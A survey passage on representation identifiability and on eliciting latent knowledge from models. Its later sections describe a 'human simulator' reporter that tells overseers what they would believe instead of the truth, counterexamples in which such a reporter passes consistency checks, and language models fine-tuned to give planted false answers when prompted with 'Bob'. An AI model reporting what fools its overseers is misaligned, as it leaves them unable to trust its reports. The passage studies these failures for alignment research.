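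These findings are compatible with vec2vec's success, because finding the right match requires much less than identical geometry. In Dar's experiments, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. But two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so even 0.5 can be enough to pick out one passage among thousands.

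### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different way to make translation fail. If translation works because of simplicity, a larger network should do worse on the same data. Galanti and colleagues observed this with faces, but their deeper networks may also have been harder to train. If it works because the data are irregular, removing facts should make translation worse even with the same translators, and the two collections need not have similar shapes. Goldwasser and colleagues have tested this only on artificial languages. If it works because of shared geometry, changing the embedding model should affect the result even with the same texts and translator.

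Jha and colleagues' experiments with parts of vec2vec removed do not show that geometry was the decisive part. Accuracy on one pair of models fell from 91% to zero without the geometric loss, but it also fell to zero without either the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators for the common code.

*Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) tested this more directly by using Conneau and colleagues' method to align English with English. The method worked perfectly when the same algorithm had produced both embeddings from different texts, but failed when different algorithms had produced them, even from the same texts. Given known word pairs, a linear map could still align these embeddings perfectly, so neither a complicated mapping nor a lack of structure in the language explains the failure. Differences in geometry might explain it,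 since a linear map can stretch an embedding as well as rotate it. Or adversarial training may have failed to find the right map, as it usually did for Finnish.

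## Do models with the same outputs share the same representations?

Dar translated between text-embedding models with little more than a rotation. Identifiability theory predicts a simple relation of this kind for one large family of models. If two models in the family always give the same probabilities, and their possible outputs are varied enough, a linear map turns one model's representations into the other's.

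### Why equal outputs imply a linear map

Most classifiers and language models compute their probabilities in the same way. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which is its representation of x. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y, such as a class or the next word. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the dot stands for the dot product and the sum covers every possible output y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and f(x) is the last hidden layer. All the earlier layers are part of f, however complicated they are.

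Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof. Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities as the first. Choose one output y₀ as a reference and divide p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x). The sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Every other output y gives one equation like this. Take M of them and stack the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a matrix B, and the second model's differences as the rows of B′. Then B f(x) = B′ f′(x). If B is invertible,

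f(x) = B⁻¹B′ f′(x).

Neither matrix depends on x, so the same linear map works for every input. The map is invertible if the representations f(x) vary in all M dimensions.

These two requirements are called the *diversity condition*, which can only hold if there are at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models usually have enough. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its representations have roughly a thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and 512-dimensional representations cannot meet the condition.

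### What a linear map leaves open

Suppose a model sorts reviews into neutral, positive and negative, with g(neutral) = (0, 0), g(positive) = (1, 0) and g(negative) = (0, 1). The first number in f(x) is then the evidence that the review is positive, and the second is the evidence that it is negative. Now multiply every representation by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds the second number to the first. To compensate, change g(positive) to (1, −1) and leave the other two as they are. The scores f(x)·g(y) stay the same:

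| Review | First model | Second model | Scores (neutral, positive, negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 0, 2, 1 |
| B | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0, −1, 2 |

Both models give review A probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. But the representations of the two reviews are at right angles in the first model (cosine similarity 0) and 45 degrees apart in the second (cosine similarity 0.71). The individual numbers in the representations also have different meanings. In the first model, the first number measures positive evidence. In the second, it measures the total of positive and negative evidence, which is closer to how emotional the review is.

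If a linear function can read something from one model, a linear function can also read it from the other. In the second model, for example, the evidence that a review is positive is the first number minus the second. Researchers who ask whether a linear probe can detect some property will therefore get the same answer for both models, but they may get different answers if they ask which unit represents the property or which reviews are most similar.

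### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

If the outputs are not diverse enough, part of the representation doesn't affect the probabilities and can be anything. With only the neutral and positive classes in the example, the second number would have no effect. It could be a nonlinear function of the review in one model and random in another.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the theorem that allows for this. Two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect the outputs, without changing the scores. The representations can have different numbers of dimensions.

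They use this to study a well-known pattern in language models, where the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In the part of the space that affects the outputs, the two differences are parallel exactly when there is a nonzero constant β such that

log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

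for every preceding text s. This equation contains only probabilities. If it holds for one model, it therefore holds for every model with the same outputs. Under further conditions, Marconato and colleagues prove similar results for other linear properties. One example is whether a linear probe on the representation of a text can predict how the model would answer the question "Is the text written in English?"

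The theorem explains why equivalent models would share such patterns, but not why any of them has the patterns. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the patterns reflect regularities in human writing. They also note that the theory is limited because the formula gives every string a probability above zero, so if some strings never occur in real text, no model in the family can match the data exactly.

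Real models don't match each other exactly either. Roeder and colleagues compared the representations of about 2,000 sentences in four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but the test is loose because models of different sizes give different probabilities. They also trained pairs of networks on small images. The representations within each pair became more linearly similar with more training, more data and wider layers.

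### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Models with nearly the same probabilities can have very different representations, even after we allow for a linear map between them. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for differences in probabilities measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure and the one behind the standard training loss.

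Their construction rearranges the classes. In a simple version, a model places pictures of four kinds of object in four directions on a plane, with cats to the east, dogs to the north, cars to the west and trucks to the south. Each f(x) has length 1 and points in the direction of its class, and each g(y) points the same way with length ρ. A second model swaps dogs and cars. No linear map turns the first arrangement into the second, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and cats and cars are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

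For a picture of a cat, the first model gives "cat" a score of ρ, "dog" and "truck" a score of 0, and "car" a score of −ρ. The second model swaps the scores of "dog" and "car". The KL divergence is the same for all four kinds of picture:

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)).

The KL divergence between the two models is 0.13 when ρ is 3, 0.015 when ρ is 6, and 0.0005 when ρ is 10, while the pictures' representations don't change. With ρ = 10, the first model assigns "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "car" for the picture of a cat, and the second model does the reverse. But both give the correct label a probability above 99.99%, and KL divergence weights each disagreement by the label's probability, so this one adds almost nothing.

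In simulated models of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the representations after the best linear alignment stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect match.

If each training input has a single correct label, the loss approaches zero as the model becomes more certain, but never reaches it. The theorem about exact equality therefore never applies, and two models can again have unrelated representations, even when both losses are arbitrarily close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues note that the problem could also affect language models, since only a few next words are usually plausible.

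### A stricter measure of closeness

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that does bound how much the representations can differ. It compares log probabilities, so the difference between one chance in 22,000 and one in 485 million has a large effect. For each output, they take its log probability in each model and divide it by the standard deviation, across inputs, of its log odds against a reference output. They then measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs. The distance is essentially the largest such variation over all outputs, or over all inputs when the roles are exchanged. In the simulated models, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

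If this distance is at most ε, then a 0-to-1 measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The distance must also cover every output except one, so for a language model it would depend on the probabilities of thousands of implausible next words.

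In the first of two experiments on trained networks, Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Two runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but arranged the classes differently. One put trucks between cars and ships, and the other put them between cars and horses. The average correlation between their representations after alignment was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs differed even though they performed about equally well. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, which may make different arrangements more likely.

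The second experiment used artificial data with 4 to 18 classes and 20 random seeds for each setting. Wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations. This agrees with what Roeder and colleagues found, and suggests that large networks may have an inductive bias towards similar solutions even though the loss does not require them.

### Earlier layers

Researchers who study the inside of a language model often care more about its middle layers than its last one. The proof for the last layer doesn't cover the middle layers, because many nonlinear steps separate them from the output. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker result that does cover them. The paper calls a representation *statistically* identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same one, up to some simple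 change, and *structurally* identifiable if it also matches the true factors behind the data.

Let f now be the layers up to the one of interest, and h the layers after it. Suppose a second trained model, split the same way into f′ and h′, computes the same function, so that h(f(x)) = h′(f′(x)) for every x. If h and h′ both preserve distances, then for any two inputs x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) equals the distance between the outputs for x and y, and so does the distance between f′(x) and f′(y). Because all these distances match, the two models' representations can differ only by a *rigid* transformation, which is a combination of rotation, reflection and shift.

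Real layers distort distances. If they stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, Nelson and colleagues prove that the two representations agree up to a rigid transformation and an error of at most

c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c depends on the number of dimensions and Δ limits how far apart two representations can be. The bound grows quickly. A distortion of only 1% already allows an error of 0.14cΔ.

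The condition on distances is demanding, because a classifier that gives almost the same probabilities to many different pictures of cats must shrink the distances between them somewhere, and the layers that do so cannot have a small L. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in large models, but argue that common training techniques push networks towards meeting it. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where they could control the distortion, reducing it made separate runs more alike.

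### Removing the rotation with ICA

A rotation still mixes all the coordinates, so Nelson and colleagues whiten each model's representations and apply linear ICA. If the two models' representations are nearly the same up to a linear map, and ICA has a clear best solution, ICA gives nearly the same axes for both, apart from their order and signs.

They tested this on pairs of separately trained models. Pythia-160M is a small language model, ResNet-18 is an image classifier, and a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. The table gives the average error after different kinds of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations:

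| Pair of models | Reordering and sign changes only | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA, then reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Finding the best rigid map requires knowing which representations belong to the same input. ICA chooses the axes without this information, yet it achieved 59% and 38% of the rigid map's improvement for the two autoencoder pairs, 40% for ResNet-18 and 25% for Pythia. So ICA removes a useful part of the ambiguity, but less than half in three of the four pairs.

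Only the autoencoders test the new theorem, because the Pythia and ResNet-18 measurements come from the layer just before the output. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but the error of 0.131 is about three times the autoencoders' error and not much below the rigid map's 0.150. They also fitted and tested each map on the same data, so the errors are smaller than they would be on new data.

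ICA can also make a representation more useful. Nelson and colleagues applied it to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, then trained classifiers to recognise cells with a disabled gene in new batches of images. For the gene MTOR, the classifiers scored 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA, where 0.5 is chance. Randomly rotating the whitened representation lowered the score to 0.679, so the choice of axes mattered.

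They also report state-of-the-art results on separating the known factors in artificial images. An ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.65 with ICA and 0.39 without it on a measure of how well each coordinate represents only one factor. The best of three specialised methods averaged 0.59. But their appendix includes QLAE, a method with discrete codes that scored higher on all four data sets.

### Identifying only the concepts of interest

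The axes that ICA selects may not correspond to anything researchers care about. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) instead start with a list of chosen concepts and ask how much data is needed to identify only those. They assume that each concept is a direction a in some hidden representation z, and that its value for an input is v = a·z. For photos, v might be how red an object is.

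The data consist of an ordinary collection and several collections that people have selected for particular values of the concepts. Suppose there is one concept, and someone selects photos in which v is close to b, with Gaussian errors of variance σ². Compared with the ordinary collection, the log density of a photo in the selected one changes by

−(v − b)²/(2σ²) + constant.

A classifier that learns to tell the two collections apart can estimate this quantity from the photos. It reveals how far v is from b, but not whether v is higher or lower. Now add a second selected collection, for photos with v close to b′. Subtracting its expression from the first cancels the v² terms and leaves

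(b − b′)v/σ² + constant,

which is v itself up to scale and shift. One concept therefore requires three collections, including the ordinary one.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that recovering n concepts requires n + 2 collections in general, if the selected values are varied enough and, for any two concepts, some collection selects for the first but not the second. For example, recovering five concepts from a hidden representation with 1,000 dimensions requires seven collections, while most earlier theorems would require around 1,000 to recover the whole representation. The seven collections leave the rest of the representation undetermined.

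The method recovered values that had an average correlation of between 0.86 and 0.98 with the true values, on artificial data with two to four concepts in three to eight dimensions. Rajendran and colleagues also tried to make the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA more truthful by shifting its representations along a direction for truth. Their version raised its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing method, but disturbed the model's other predictions more than the existing method did. This experiment doesn't test the theorem, because it assumes that the model already represents truth as a direction.

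### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers who name individual units in a network based only on its outputs have the same problem as the psychologist who names factors. They can also examine the network's internal activations, but even these don't always lead to one answer.

A common tool for this purpose is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It encodes each list of activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original list from the longer one. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and too many nonzero numbers. Researchers treat each number in the longer list as a feature and try to interpret it from the texts that activate it.

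Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The effect also appeared in several layers of three language models and on two data sets. An older design, which penalises the total size of the feature activations, was more consistent than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest ones, even when both were equally sparse. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

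The low overlap could have several causes. The model may have many more real features than the autoencoder has room for, so each run finds a different selection. The same activations may also have several equally sparse descriptions, in which case the features are not identifiable from this objective. Or training may stop before it reaches the best description. A larger autoencoder could help in the first case but not in the second. More data may not help much either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from October 2026, argues that even autoencoders that function well are not guaranteed to learn reproducible features.

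In some cases, the objective even favours the wrong features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose a model represents "is a question" and "is polite" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are always present with strength 1 in the available texts. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each needs two nonzero numbers with a total size of 2. One with a single feature halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well with one number of size 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

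### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A *circuit* is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several different circuits can explain the same behaviour. This can happen when a network has redundant parts.

Suppose a network decides on loans using two hidden units. One is active if the applicant has a high income, the other if the applicant lives in certain postcodes, and the network approves the loan if at least one is active. If the two units always agree in the test data, either one alone reproduces every decision in that data. A researcher who finds the income unit first might conclude that the network ignores postcodes, although it would approve a low-income applicant who lives in one of those postcodes.

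A stricter definition could resolve this case by also requiring that removing the circuit changes the behaviour. Only the two units together would then qualify as a circuit, because if either is removed alone, the other still produces the same decisions.

A single circuit can have more than one interpretation. Consider a unit that is active only when both of its inputs are active. If "active" means "true", the unit computes "and". If "active" means "false", its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". The weights and activations are the same under both interpretations, so researchers can choose between them only by finding out what the inputs represent and how later layers use the output.

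## Can training make a model report what it knows?

Suppose developers train a language model on plenty of English text and plenty of text in Klingon, an alien language, but on no translations between them, and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how anyone could then train it to give its best English translation of a Klingon sentence. In some sense the model "knows" what the sentence means, since it can predict what is likely to follow. But training it to predict Klingon does not reward it for expressing that knowledge in English. Anchor pairs would help, but nobody can supply them without a bilingual speaker.

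Unpaired translation methods might find a good mapping, especially if the two languages have a similar geometry, but Christiano also wanted the model to explain words that have no English equivalent. For example, it should be able to say that a Klingon word seems to refer to a small animal, perhaps like a frog, and how sure it is. There is also no particular reason to expect unpaired translation methods to use everything the model has learned.

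Human ratings aren't a suitable objective, because a rater who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two translations is better. Another option is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person judges. Suppose the models disagree about whether the word "qapla" refers to a big success or only a small one. The evidence is spread thinly over many sentences, and interpreting any of them requires agreement about the other words in it. The models may not be able to produce the evidence either, just as fluent Spanish speakers can't list the sentences they learned a word from.

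Christiano tentatively proposed training a helper model:

1. The helper explains Klingon phrases in English.
2. A person reads the explanations and predicts the next word of a real Klingon text.
3. Training adjusts the helper to make the person's predictions more accurate.
4. The person uses the same helper to rate translations, and these ratings train the translator.

The proposal can fail because accurate predictions don't require correct explanations. If the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper can give the person that word without explaining anything. In the extreme case, the helper is another copy of the language model. The proposal therefore needs a way to favour real explanations over such shortcuts, and Christiano had no credible one.

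The same difficulty would arise with any knowledge that a model has and people lack. If a model predicts that a business plan will make money, but nobody can check the patterns it relied on, the user has to either trust the prediction or ignore it.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building that protects a diamond, the SmartVault, to illustrate the general problem. A model called the predictor takes a plan for operating the building's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. A search then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

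Some plans might look good only because they put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent this trick somewhere in its internal state to predict the video correctly. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a network that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

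At least two reporters answer all of these training questions correctly. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. They differ only where people would be fooled:

| Situation | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
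|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond stolen in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond stolen behind a perfect fake picture | No | "No" | "Yes" |

This is an off-data ambiguity, since both reporters have the same training loss. If the labelers make mistakes, the problem is worse, because the human simulator copies the mistakes and so has a lower loss than the direct translator.

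Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for a plausible situation in which it could produce a bad reporter. One such situation defeats the method, however unlikely it is. The results therefore describe the worst case and don't estimate how often training would go wrong.

### Better training data

An obvious remedy is to add training examples that fool most people. Someone could operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label the video truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. It would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

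AI assistants could teach people that physics, but explaining something to people may take far more computation than learning it by *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. If so, the predictor would still know more than its human overseers for any realistic amount of computation.

The remaining option is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, which generalises the idea behind the Klingon helper. But this model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "room", so people could use it to predict videos but would not know how to answer their own questions with it. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*, and consider it a central part of the problem.

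### Penalties and their counterexamples

If both reporters fit the data perfectly, even a small penalty added to the loss can determine which one has the lower loss. The aim is to find a penalty that is always higher for the human simulator.

A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator only while it is simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its size is fixed. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, and those definitions can become longer as the predictor's way of representing the world becomes less like ours. If the predictor represents fields and atoms instead of objects, even "a person is in the room" may need a very long definition, and at some point the direct translator becomes more complex than the human simulator.

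Penalising computation time has a similar weakness. The human simulator has to compute what a human would believe after watching the video, whereas the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. The penalty therefore favours the direct translator only if the training questions require difficult reasoning. Otherwise, the simulator's computation time stays fixed while translation takes longer as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues think that a clever choice of training questions might still give the direct translator the advantage.

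Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations. If the predictor calculates events first and the video last, an honest reporter needs only the calculations up to the theft, while the human simulator also needs the video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late results. This can fail if a robber first installs a perfect fake picture and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the picture is up, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may still steal it, so the human simulator can answer before the honest reporter can.

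The human simulator also works with any predictor that produces a video, while the direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. Penalising reporters that work with many predictors should therefore favour the translator. But a human simulator could check whether it is connected to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of many atoms that all follow the same few laws would be.

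Finally, developers could compare answers across situations. If two robberies are almost identical but the reporter admits only the one that left visible evidence, something is wrong. A more sophisticated simulator could pass this test by working out which set of answers would look consistent to the people checking. The computation this takes might depend mostly on how thorough their checks are, not on the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample is far from watertight.

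The Alignment Research Center, which had published their report, then offered prizes for new ideas. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. These are some of the main ideas, with the counterexample to each:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses the state as a random number to pick a story that fits the video |
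| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | The reporter encodes information in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the state changes slightly | The state may consist of sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so the honest reporter changes abruptly too |
| Penalise reading many parts of the state | What people will believe may depend on fewer parts than what is true |
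| Compress the state so that it no longer reveals the video | The compression keeps only what a person would believe |

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the last counterexample may require too much computation to be realistic. None of the counterexamples comes from an experiment, so they show only that these penalties aren't guaranteed to work, not that the penalties would fail in practice. In the 2021 report, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

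### Can a finite set of easy cases be enough?

In 2022, a group of researchers argued that no automatic method could solve ontology identification from a finite set of easy cases. Suppose that such a method exists and always produces a reporter with two properties:

- It is safe, so it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
- It generalises, so it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

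Since the new "yes" answers are certain to be correct, the developers can add those cases to the easy set and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor with the information needed for another step, they can repeat this until the reporter is right about every case.

The researchers found this conclusion hard to believe, because extending a concept to an unfamiliar situation depends on what people value. An operation that turned a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule, would leave its organs looking normal, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. A few thousand labelled examples of healthy dogs and safe diamonds don't seem to contain this difference. But the researchers had no formal proof and described their work as early-stage.

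One objection is that a model can keep improving forever without reaching a complete answer. Suppose each round teaches an essay classifier to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. The classifier handles new cases after every round, but even after infinitely many rounds it has only learned to ignore blank spaces. The guarantee that no round adds mistakes is also very strong. If each round independently had a 99% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of having added none after 100 rounds would be only 37%.

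A reporter could also leave unclear cases unresolved. The SmartVault only needs to find a plan for which the answer is clearly "yes", and Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers.

Identifiability limits what a reporter can guarantee. If two possible worlds agree on every easy case but disagree about a harder one, a reporter that must never be wrong can't answer "yes" to the harder one. But treating this as a practical limit would rule out almost all learning. Photos labelled "cat" and "dog" fit countless other rules, and classifiers still usually learn the intended one.

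Some researchers therefore think that training may produce the right translation by default. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so the most natural thing for a model to learn might be to read off the result. One researcher replied that machine learning has many examples of good generalisation, but none yet of this kind, and that relying on it without better arguments would be frightening. Experiments on language models have since provided some evidence on the question.

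### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's internal activations for each text and subtracts the average for all "Yes" texts or all "No" texts, so that the final word itself matters less. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

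[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. Alone, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time. The second term requires one of the probabilities to be close to 0, but alone it would allow the probe to label every text false. Both terms are zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

Across ten data sets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also started the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on UnifiedQA was still 83.8% accurate.

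The loss doesn't determine which answer is "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate in their evaluation. The swap leaves only two candidates, like 10x and 10 − 10x, but the loss also allows many other functions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every way of dividing the questions into two groups gives a perfect solution. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, and set p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The loss for each question is then

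[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions. One gives the correct answers, and another might depend on whether the question has an even number of letters. A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It shows that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be modified to give any chosen set of answers without changing the loss.

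The theorems don't show that training would find these solutions, or that a linear probe could represent them all. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the probes learn, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods could identify whether a review was positive without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, with them. The other two methods mostly detected the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy.

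In a more realistic test, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the final word of the text.

A third prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion about the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and were accurate on other topics. The other methods mostly gave the correct answers.

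Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency checks to have the same problem. A language model has to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they write, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

### Models with planted false answers

In those experiments the researchers added a distraction to the prompt. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead trained models to give false answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve tasks, and the models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in a "Bob" prompt only if its first digit was one too high.

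The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice. On those prompts the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either, and prompts with Bob show which one it learned.

The probes tended to track the truth, especially in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's answers (0.53)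 and one trained and tested with Alice (0.87).

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. CCS is attractive mainly because it can use unlabelled data, but here adding that data made it perform worse.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without correcting them. They recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across layers for Alice's easy questions and flagged outputs far from it. Given one random hard question from Bob and one from Alice, the best detectors gave Bob's the more suspicious score 95% of the time on average.

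This is encouraging evidence for the direct translator, but the test was much easier than the SmartVault problem. The models had probably learned most of the true answers before the researchers added Bob's errors, and the fine-tuning changed the models only slightly. The tasks also used familiar human concepts, such as sums and the locations of cities, so the probes didn't have to translate from concepts that humans don't share.

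### Labels from the model itself

More recent methods ask a model to label a whole data set and look for the labels that fit together best. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call theirs *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It searches for the labels with the highest value of

α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

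where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability that the pretrained model gives it, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others. Giving every example the same label would also score well on this part, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

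On tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, ICM did as well as training on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues also tested whether ICM could identify which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time, again matching training on the correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. This is some evidence that the model was not acting as a human simulator in that task, since labels that copied the annotators' guesses would have been much less accurate.

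The researchers then used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as a version trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another AI model, the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, assigned the scores.

ICM failed on a task designed to defeat it. In each pair of poems, Wen and colleagues labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better, but they asked the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to this rule.

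*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods as a search for the simplest set of behaviours, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model. If so, the choice among coherent sets of labels depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Truth may often be the simplest concept that fits, but a common human belief could be simpler.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether elicitation methods find truth when they could find another feature instead. They tested CCS, a probe trained on easy labelled questions, and a method related to ICM that needs less compute. In one experiment, they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to classify public statements by either accuracy or political leaning. Most methods found political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy.

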